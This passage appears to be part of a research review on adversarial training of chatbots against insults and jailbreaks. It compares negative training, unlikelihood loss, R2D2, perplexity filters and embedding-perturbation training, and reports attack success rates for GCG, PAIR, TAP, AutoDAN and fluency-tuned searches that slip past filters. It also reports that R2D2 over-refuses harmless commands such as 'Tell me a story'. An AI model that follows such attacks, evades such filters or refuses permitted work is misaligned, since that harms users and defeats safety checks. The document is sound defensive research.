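| Switchboard | 1,000 | 2.4% / 5% | 43.0 | 2.1% / 4% | 42.8 |
| Switchboard | 2,500 | 1.3% / 2.6% | 43.5 | 1.5% / 1.6% | 43.2 |
| OpenSubtitles | none | 40.7% / 36.6% | 70.8 | 19.2% / 13.6% | 70.8 |
| OpenSubtitles | 500 | 5.8% / 12.2% | 77.9 | 5.2% / 6.6% | 73.5 |
| OpenSubtitles | 1,000 | 5.2% / 7% | 68.8 | 9.2% / 4.6% | 68.9 |
| OpenSubtitles | 2,500 | 4.8% / 6% | 74.1 | 3.4% / 3.6% | 75.9 |

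With the original 500 targets, the hit rate on unseen sentences fell by 84% for Ubuntu and 67% for OpenSubtitles, but by only half for Switchboard. Hits on the Switchboard model's own training targets had fallen by 86%, so much of what it learned applied only to those sentences.

Paraphrases closed most of this gap. With 2,500 targets, the unseen hit rate on Switchboard was 2.6%, and the search found no hits on Ubuntu. Variety may not be the only reason, because 20 passes over a list five times as long also allow more updates. Training on the original list for 100 passes would have separated the two explanations.

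The trained-target rates are harder to compare from row to row. A rate of 0.04% is one target in 2,500, which is impossible on a list of 500, so these figures evidently cover the enlarged list. According to the written summary, training brought the rate on trained targets below 5% for every dataset, but four of the OpenSubtitles figures are higher, up to 9.2%.

Perplexity barely changed on Switchboard, and on Ubuntu it rose by 4% to 7% with the longest list. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10% with 500 targets, fell below its starting value with 1,000 and rose again with 2,500. This erratic pattern suggests that results vary considerably between runs, but the table reports only one figure for each setting.

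### The penalty on common words

Negative training can also make harmless words less probable. Insults often contain words like "you" and "are", so penalizing every token of every target penalizes these words hundreds of times per pass. He and Glass found that frequent words in the target list sometimes became improbable even in ordinary conversation, especially when λ was small.

They solved this by exempting the most frequent words from the penalty. The exempt tokens were "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the end marker. For example, when the target is "i hate you", only "hate" receives the negative update.

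Even with seven tokens exempt from the penalty, negative training made nearly every word in the malicious targets less probable, not just the offensive ones. He and Glass found this by comparing individual words before and after training, and the effect was stronger without the exemption. They would have preferred to lower the probability of only the key words, such as "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge", and they left open whether negative training can teach a model manners.

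Researchers have since found a similar problem when training models to do mathematics. Wrong answers share many tokens with right ones, so penalizing a wrong answer can also make the right answer less probable. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) proposes identifying the tokens responsible and reducing the penalty on them, which is more selective than exempting words because they are common.

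A penalty also doesn't teach the model what to say instead. Probabilities must sum to one, so lowering one token raises others. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that each other token's raw score rises in proportion to its current probability. If training pushes down "turnip" after "you are a", the model's next most likely choice gains the most, whether that is "genius" or another insult. Adversarial training of classifiers avoids this uncertainty by pairing each adversarial input with the correct label. He and Glass draw the same contrast, between training a model to do the right thing and training it not to do the wrong thing.

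### The same method against stock replies

He and Glass also used negative training to make their models less repetitive. The model replies to each message in the training data, and any reply that makes up more than a set share of its recent output becomes a negative example. This is closer to the original derivation, because the inputs are real messages and the penalized replies are ones the model actually produces.

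On Switchboard, the share of the most common reply fell from 37.4% to 9.8%, about the same as in the real conversations. On OpenSubtitles it fell from 20% to 0.6%, although perplexity rose from 70.8 to 75.7. Some of the more varied replies had nothing to do with the message.

The end marker again caused a problem because it appears in every penalized reply. The models began to write long, ungrammatical replies because ending one had become improbable. Removing the penalty on the marker made replies extremely short, so He and Glass reduced the penalty to a tenth.

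Human raters then compared 300 replies per dataset from before and after training. On Switchboard, they preferred the new replies 36% of the time and the old ones 18%; the rest were ties. The difference was smaller on Ubuntu (21% to 14%) and smaller still on OpenSubtitles (23% to 19%), where it could easily be due to chance. He and Glass report no such ratings for the models they trained against insults.

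### Attack and training as one min-max problem

Other researchers arrived at a similar penalty from a different problem. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For every token they want the model to avoid, they add

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p)

where p is the token's probability. The loss rises from zero as p does, so lowering it makes the token less probable. In greedily decoded text, unlikelihood training cut the share of repeated four-word sequences from 43% to 5%, compared with 0.5% in human writing. Welleck and colleagues describe negative training as a related method, and *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), which applies their loss to dialogue, cites it as close earlier work.

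The universal search for racist text uses the same quantity in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues choose the trigger that minimizes the sum of log(1 − p) over the target tokens, which is the same as maximizing the sum of −log(1 − p). Their search raises the unlikelihood loss by changing the trigger, and unlikelihood training lowers it by changing the weights. Together they form a single problem:

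min over weights of { max over triggers of [average over targets and user texts of the sum of −log(1 − p)] }

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this min-max form for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. The form is appealing because a loss near zero on the best permitted trigger guarantees that no permitted trigger can make the target tokens probable, including triggers that nobody has found.

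Neither of the two text papers tackled the whole problem. Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2 without retraining it, while Welleck and colleagues trained against repetition without searching for triggers. Negative training does both, with a separate input for each target and the log-probability of the whole target as the loss:

min over weights of { sum over targets of [max over inputs of log P(target | input)] + λ × ordinary loss }

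Like the loss in the universal search, the unlikelihood loss has a very weak gradient for improbable tokens. At the Ubuntu threshold, where p is about 0.017, negative training, which lowers the log-probability directly, pushes a token's raw score down 58 times as strongly. Unlikelihood training therefore fades out as a token becomes improbable, but it would hardly affect the improbable insults that He and Glass count as hits. Negative training does affect them, but it needs a stopping rule because its push never fades.

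Training on the worst input is a sound way to reduce the inner maximum. Danskin's theorem implies that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small step that lowers the loss at the maximizing input also lowers the maximum. But the input has to be the true maximizer. Suppose one trigger gives a loss of 5 and another gives 3, and the search finds only the second. Training can reduce that loss from 3 to 1 while the maximum stays at 5.

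Mądry and colleagues had evidence that their image attack came close to the maximum loss. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. Text searches have a worse record, and even the stronger gibbs-enum of 2018 missed many replies that the Ubuntu models were known to give. The loss a text search finds is only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so a low hit rate doesn't guarantee that every allowed input has a low loss, which is the guarantee that makes the min-max form attractive.

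### Testing with the search used for training

The results in the table use gibbs-enum both to find the training inputs and to measure the improvement, so a lower hit rate could mean either that fewer working inputs exist or that the search has become worse at finding them.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that training image classifiers against an attack that takes a single gradient step made the classifiers' gradients misleading. The training had made the loss sharply curved around each image, so one gradient no longer pointed towards a strong attack. One such classifier mislabeled 26.6% of images when they attacked it using its own gradients, but 36.3% when they computed the altered images on a different network, with no access to the classifier's weights.

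Gibbs-enum is less exposed to this problem because it tests its shortlisted words exactly. But it still uses the gradient to pick the shortlist, and training could make the gradient a worse guide. An easy check would be to run gibbs-enum on the trained model's own ordinary replies. If it still found inputs for most of them, the drop in malicious hits would be more convincing. He and Glass don't report this check, or tests with another search method or with inputs found on a different model.

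A longer search might also find more inputs that work. He and Glass note that larger search settings give slightly higher hit rates. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier trained against a seven-step attack, which labeled 50.0% of images correctly under that attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. That drop in accuracy is modest. Running the 2018 version of gibbs-enum on the dialogue models would have shown whether their robustness also dropped only modestly.

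### Unseen sentences and unseen kinds of input

The test list is easier than "unseen" implies, because its published examples are rewordings of training targets, such as "you are so stupid" for "you are stupid". A model that had only learned to avoid "stupid" would do well on both. The results therefore show that the penalty extends to new sentences with the same offensive words. Leaving a whole category, such as refusals to help, out of training and then testing on it would show whether the model had learned anything broader about hostility.

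A more important question is whether training on jumbles makes insults less probable after normal messages, and the table does not appear to answer it. The results for unrestricted and plausible inputs must come from separate models, because a single model has only one perplexity on a given test set, and the perplexities after training differ for the same dataset and number of targets. On Ubuntu with 500 targets, for example, they are 60.4 and 60.0. Each model was apparently trained and tested with its own kind of input.

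The paper therefore reports no test of plausible inputs on a model trained on unrestricted ones. The drop from 5.2% to 1.4% on unseen Ubuntu targets shows that training on plausible inputs protects against more plausible inputs from the same search, but not whether training on unrestricted inputs would have protected as well.

He and Glass compared the models' replies to ordinary messages before and after training. The ten best replies found by beam search overlapped by more than 90%, and they conclude that training made the model more robust to adversarial inputs while leaving its normal behavior intact. The overlap is good evidence that the training did little harm, but it doesn't show whether insults became rarer under sampling, because they were unlikely to be among the ten best replies in the first place.

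The team could have measured that without a search, by computing the probability of each malicious sentence after each real message from the test conversations, before and after training. Repeating the training with the same penalties attached to randomly chosen real messages would then have shown whether finding inputs with gibbs-enum was worth the computation.

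## Whether unnatural strings make good training negatives

He and Glass's experiments did not settle whether training on jumbles also makes insults less likely after ordinary messages. If it doesn't, developers would do better to train on inputs people might type and handle jumbles another way.

### Reasons to expect little benefit

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, argue that test inputs should be well-formed natural language, because only such inputs represent failures that users may meet. They add that earlier research on adversarial text had not examined whether the inputs it found help to explain where and why a model goes wrong. Developers can investigate the topic or tone of a fluent question that provokes an insult, but they can learn little from a string of fragments.

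A filter can also catch jumbles before they reach the model. This requires no retraining, so it can't damage the model's ordinary conversation.

A more serious worry is that the model may learn only to respond differently to nonsense. Jumbled strings are easy to recognize, so if every bad reply in the training data follows one, the model can lower its loss by saying something bland after nonsense, without changing its replies to normal messages. A new search would still show a large improvement, because it would mostly try more nonsense.

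### Reasons to expect a real one

Search can find failures that are too rare for ordinary testing because it looks for them directly instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. Suppose developers try 500,000 ordinary questions and see no insults. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million messages a day would insult about 600 people daily. But search helps ordinary users only if the failures it finds have the same cause as the ones they would encounter.

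Protection against deliberate attacks doesn't depend on that assumption. An attacker can copy an unnatural string from a website as easily as a sentence, and Perez and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one input that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Training that covers only likely messages leaves the model open to attacks that use unlikely ones.

The third reason is that an insult is a bad reply whatever came before it. Nobody can say what the right answer to a jumble of tokens is, but a model that learns not to answer one with abuse has not learned anything false. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial training of image classifiers, which teaches a network to ignore small changes to its input, from training on prompts that a search has built from scratch, which restricts what the model can output. If the training does restrict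 the output, it should matter little whether the prompt was natural.

### How a penalty could carry over

The last step of a language model's computation shows what this depends on. The model condenses the text so far into a vector, h, and gives each token v a raw score equal to the dot product of h and the token's output embedding. Suppose one training step lowers the log-probability of v after a jumble. Looking only at v's output embedding, the score of v after an ordinary message then changes by

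change in score = −η × (1 − p) × (h after the jumble · h after the ordinary message)

Here η is the size of the training step and p is the probability of v after the jumble. If the two vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), their dot product is 4, so the penalty also affects the ordinary message. If the second vector is instead (1, −2), the dot product is 0 and the penalty has no effect on that message.

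The vector h also depends on what the model has already written in its reply. After "you are a", h may be quite similar for a jumble and for an ordinary message, because the most recent words are the same. A penalty on the insult that comes next could then carry over well from jumbles to ordinary messages. The first word of a reply depends more on the user's message, so a penalty there may carry over less.

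Training also changes the layers that produce h. These layers can learn to map jumbles to a separate region where insults score low, while leaving ordinary messages where they were. Critics of unnatural negatives expect this shortcut. The formula doesn't determine which of the two outcomes occurs in practice, so answering the question requires testing a model on a different kind of input from the one it was trained on. He and Glass, Wichers and colleagues, and Arockiaraj and colleagues all tested their retrained models on more attacks of the same kind.

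### R2D2: training on gradient-found strings

The fullest published comparison comes from HarmBench, a standard set of tests for attacks and defenses. It covers harmful requests, such as for malware or a harassing message, rather than toxic replies, and a model fails if it tries to comply. The group that built HarmBench also used it to test R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a method that trains a model on strings found by GCG.

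GCG took about 20 minutes to find one string for a model with 7 billion weights. Eight new strings at each of 500 training steps would have taken about 1,300 hours on one GPU. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts and continues to improve them as the model changes:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool. Each has a target, the opening of a reply that complies with the request.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each prompt against the current model, to make its target more probable.
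3. Compute the losses on the updated prompts and on a batch of harmless conversations, and adjust the weights.
4. After every 50 training steps, reset a fifth of the pool so that the strings stay varied.

The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. The loss has three terms:

total loss = −log(1 − P(target | prompt)) − log P(refusal | prompt) + ordinary loss

Mazeika and colleagues call the first term the away loss. It applies the unlikelihood loss described earlier to the probability of the whole target. The second term, the toward loss, makes a fixed refusal more probable, and negative training has no equivalent. The third term is ordinary training on the harmless conversations.

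Like other unlikelihood losses, the away loss shrinks as the model becomes less likely to comply. Once compliance is improbable, most of the training signal comes from the toward loss.

### What R2D2 protected against

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had built from the same base and trained to be helpful but not to avoid harmful output. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model tried to comply.

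| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | about 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG strings optimized on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Universal search, adapted | 62.3% | 0.0% |
| GBDA | 62.8% | 0.2% |
| Prompts that a language model writes without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Handwritten jailbreak templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Templates that a program mutates and selects (AutoDAN) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
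| Persuasive rewordings | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Rewriting by a language model with feedback (PAIR) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| The same with branching (TAP) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted nearly all the strings found by gradient-guided search, including those from searches it had not trained against. Strings optimized on other models and strings from the universal search worked least often. If training had only made R2D2's gradients misleading, as Tramèr and colleagues saw in image classifiers, these strings should have worked better than those from a direct search on R2D2. The protection against jumbled strings therefore looks real.

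The results for natural language are mixed. Compliance with plain requests and the success of the handwritten templates both fell by about four fifths. But PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewording the request after seeing how the target responds, became only 18% and 9% less successful. Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 helped least against methods unlike GCG and suggest training against several different attacks.

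The drop on plain requests is limited evidence that training on jumbles can change responses to ordinary text, because each training prompt was a harmful request in plain words followed by a searched suffix. The model could have learned to refuse by attending only to the request. Zephyr, which had no such training, complied with most requests with or without a suffix. A third model, trained in the same way on the requests without suffixes, would have shown how much the suffixes contributed. He and Glass's searched inputs contain no such readable request, so any transfer from them would have to come through the penalized reply.

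The detailed results also suggest that R2D2 learned to treat nonsense as a sign of a harmful request. HarmBench includes 100 requests that come with a passage of text, such as a description of a person to be deceived.

| Attack on requests with a passage | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 86% | 48% |
| GCG | 90% | 21% |
| GBDA | 81% | 0.8% |
| Universal search, adapted | 77% | 0% |

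R2D2 was much more likely to refuse a request when a jumble was added to it. On Zephyr, the same additions changed the rate by less than ten percentage points in either direction. R2D2 had become more robust to ordinary requests too, since the rate in the first row fell from 86% to 48%, but much of its extra robustness depended on the presence of a jumble, which an attacker who knew this could leave out.

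### What it cost, and a lesson in grammar

R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues compare this with 6.5 for Mistral's instruction-tuned model and conclude that R2D2 preserved general performance. They don't give a score for Zephyr, the comparison model in the safety tests.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found a larger drawback by chatting with R2D2. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also refused a request for dangerous instructions when it was phrased as a command, but answered the polite version. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that sentence pattern.

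Many standard ability tests miss this problem because, unlike safety tests, they omit the chat template (the markers that set off the user's turn). A model can therefore refuse almost everything in chat and still look capable on a multiple-choice exam.

Learning a sentence pattern would also explain part of the first table. The handwritten templates contain the original request word for word, so a model that recognizes its usual wording can refuse it, whereas PAIR and TAP change the wording. This explanation is incomplete, because prompts that a language model wrote without feedback also failed against R2D2. Whether an attack reads naturally is not enough to predict whether it will succeed. Its similarity to the training prompts also seems to matter, in more than one respect.

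### Negatives that a language model writes

Perez and colleagues had earlier shown how to collect natural failures in bulk. They attacked a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. They gave another copy of Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a classifier labeled 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

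The chatbot gave these offensive replies when the team sampled one answer per question, whereas the hits from He and Glass's gradient search could be replies that sampling would almost never produce. Penalizing a reply that the model has sampled is also closer to the expected-risk derivation behind negative training. About 2% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid human adversaries had written for an existing dataset.

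Natural failures are also easier to diagnose. The team looked at common phrases in the offensive replies and traced one cruel joke to 546 occurrences in Gopher's training text, where developers could delete it. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset.

The method also has limits, since it finds only questions that a language model is likely to write and replies that the classifier recognizes as offensive. When the team used reinforcement learning to make the questions more provocative, the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Training on these would mostly teach the model about one question. Fluent questions, like the jumbled strings found by search, can be poor negatives when too many of them are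 alike.

Perez and colleagues suggest using the failures for unlikelihood training and cite He and Glass's results in support, but they did not do this training themselves. They also encourage gradient-based searches for more realistic inputs, which several methods described earlier attempt. Collecting natural failures doesn't require a model as large as Gopher, since Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) built a similar pipeline from smaller public models in *No Offense Taken*.

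### Filtering jumbles instead of training on them

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the suggestion that a filter is enough. Their filter blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest found in a list of plainly worded harmful requests. A second version checked each stretch of ten tokens separately, so that a long ordinary sentence couldn't mask a jumbled string. On five open chat models, the first version caught at least 99% of GCG's strings and the second caught all of them.

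The two filters also blocked 6% and 9% of normal instructions, respectively, averaged over the models. If one prompt in a million were an attack, the second filter would block about 90,000 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped. Jain and colleagues consider this unacceptable for a filter on its own, though a system could send suspicious prompts to a further check instead of rejecting them. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, because perplexity varies so much among ordinary texts that any threshold will either block many harmless texts or miss many attacks.

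They also tried paraphrasing each prompt with ChatGPT before passing it to the target model. On Vicuna, this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack, but it made replies to normal instructions noticeably worse. Like the masking defense of Mehrabi and colleagues, paraphrasing does not change the model's weights.

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can add a fluency term to the search. In 2023 this mostly failed, because the optimizer could not make strings both fluent and effective. The best compromise used ten tokens, succeeded 52% of the time and got past the stricter filter 32% of the time. If these outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would do both. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported a search that worked against a strongly safety-trained model behind a perplexity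 filter. Filters therefore somewhat weaken the case for training on extreme jumbles, but not the case for training on milder ones.

A filter also protects only the system that runs it, so someone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Safety training has a similar weakness because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a person with the weights can fine-tune it away and doesn't need adversarial strings.

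### Natural negatives against unnatural attacks

The same paper reports a test in the opposite direction from R2D2's. Searching for new GCG strings throughout training would have taken too much computation, so the team trained on harmful prompts written by people. They fine-tuned LLaMA on ordinary instructions, but 20% of the time they drew a harmful prompt paired with a refusal instead.

This training had almost no effect on searched strings, which succeeded 96% of the time without it and 95% to 96% with it. But it barely worked on natural prompts either. The model still complied with 94% of plain harmful requests, down from 95%, or with 89% when the team started from a model already trained on instructions. These results therefore can't show whether stronger training on natural prompts would also protect against searched strings.

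The team also tried lowering the probability of the bad reply paired with each human-written prompt, as negative training does. The model began to repeat "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. Using fewer harmful prompts made it repeat a single token, and the team did not measure its robustness because the model was unusable. The collapse that He and Glass's stopping rule was meant to prevent can therefore happen with natural inputs too, because the penalty itself causes it.

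### Perturbing embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the token search altogether. Their method, CAT, starts from a harmful request and adds a small vector δ to the embedding of each token. Ten gradient steps then adjust these vectors to make a harmful reply more probable:

new δ = δ + α × sign(gradient of log P(harmful reply | request + δ))

Here α is the step size, and a limit keeps each vector to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size. The model then trains on ordinary conversations and on the perturbed request, with a toward loss for a refusal and an away loss for the harmful reply.

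Training can skip the rounding step that made He and Glass's continuous search fail, because the model can process the altered embeddings directly. One adversarial example takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation over a whole training run by a factor of 299. But they assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would lower the factor to about 75.

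The two methods also differ in the away loss. Xhonneux's team tried R2D2's version, which uses log(1 − p), and got a much worse balance of safety and usefulness. They instead lower log p directly and add a cut-off beyond which the loss has almost no effect, which serves a similar purpose to He and Glass's stopping rule. Their second method, CAPO, does not train on ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version and pushes the gap between refusal and harmful reply towards a set value, which gives training a stopping point.

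Perturbed embeddings are even less natural than jumbled strings, since no text corresponds to them, but training on them still protected models against text attacks. PAIR succeeded on 4 of 40 requests against a version of Zephyr trained with CAT, compared with 16 of 40 against R2D2, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. PAIR still often succeeded against two other models trained with CAT. A small Microsoft model trained with CAPO resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on all 40 requests, although with only 40 requests the true success rate could still be around 7%.

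The team also ran the control that R2D2 lacked, training Gemma, a Google model, with CAPO but without perturbing the requests. Its robustness did not improve, so the perturbations were necessary, at least for that model. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to perturbed embeddings and robustness to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 fits a comparison of only about four models.

These results weaken the objection that a negative is useless if nobody could type it, but they don't show that jumbles make good negatives. A perturbed request stays close to a real request in the model's embedding space, while a jumble can be far from any message a user would write. The training may carry over because the examples are close to ordinary inputs, even if no person could produce them. CAT and CAPO also share some of R2D2's weakness. Xhonneux and colleagues saw their models refuse commands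 but accept polite versions of them, though the models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did.

*MixAT* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding some attacks made of real tokens to the embedding perturbations. It takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). That paper also cites a 2025 result on searched suffixes, in which training on suffixes of one length protected against attacks whose length grew with the square of the training length. If that holds widely, short jumbles could be efficient negatives against long ones, though the result doesn't cover fluent messages. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) develops a theory of why protection against altered embeddings should extend to text.

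All of these methods train on harmful requests. To use them against toxic replies, a developer could perturb the embeddings of ordinary chat messages and penalize the insults that become more probable. The inputs would then stay close to what people say, which neither gibbs-enum nor the universal search ensures.

### Searched prefixes that reduce bias

A searched string can also improve a model's output without any training. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020) adapts the universal search to find prefixes that make GPT-2 describe different demographic groups more evenly. The search uses generated texts that a classifier has labeled as desirable or undesirable. According to *ROBBIE* (2023), which reimplements the method, each token swap should lower the loss on the desirable texts and raise it on the undesirable ones. The developer then puts the finished prefix in front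 of every prompt.

The 2020 experiments compared pairs of groups by gender, race and sexual orientation. For each pair, the prefixes narrowed the gap in how negatively the small GPT-2 portrayed the two groups. The same search with a different objective could widen or reverse the gap.

The string's unnaturalness doesn't matter here, because the developer can insert it automatically instead of having users type it. But the prefix doesn't change the weights, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the original behavior. It also adds text to every conversation, including the great majority that would have gone well without it. Someone who wants the model itself to assign less probability to insults still has to train it and choose the negatives.

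### An experiment that would decide

The published results can't settle the choice, because R2D2 and Jain's experiment used different models, losses and training data. A direct test would train two copies of one chat model on the same toxic replies and change only the inputs that precede them. One copy would get jumbled strings from a gradient search, and the other would get fluent messages written by a language model and chosen to make the replies equally probable before training. Both copies would get the same number of negatives and updates, and the same ordinary conversations.

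Each copy would then face new attacks of both kinds. The two explanations make different predictions about the cross-tests:

| Training negatives | New jumbles | New fluent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbles | Fewer toxic replies either way | Fewer only if the penalty carries over |
| Fluent messages | Fewer only if the penalty carries over | Fewer toxic replies either way |

If the copy trained on jumbles did about as well on fluent messages as the other copy, that would answer the objection that it had only learned to treat nonsense as suspect. If it improved only on jumbles, a filter would be the simpler remedy. A further comparison should give each method the same computation instead of the same number of negatives, since finding a jumble can take far longer than writing a question.

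The attacks used for testing should come from a different search algorithm and a different language model from those used in training. The training list should leave out whole categories of toxic reply, such as threats, so that the model can't pass the test just by avoiding particular words. The team should also directly measure the probability of toxic replies after ordinary messages, and check that the model still responds normally to harmless but unusual text such as code, misspellings and mixtures of languages. A model that had learned to treat nonsense as a sign of attack would probably do badly on that last check.

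Each copy would need a list of about 600 test targets to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 2% from one of 5%. Each condition would also need several training runs, since results can vary between runs.
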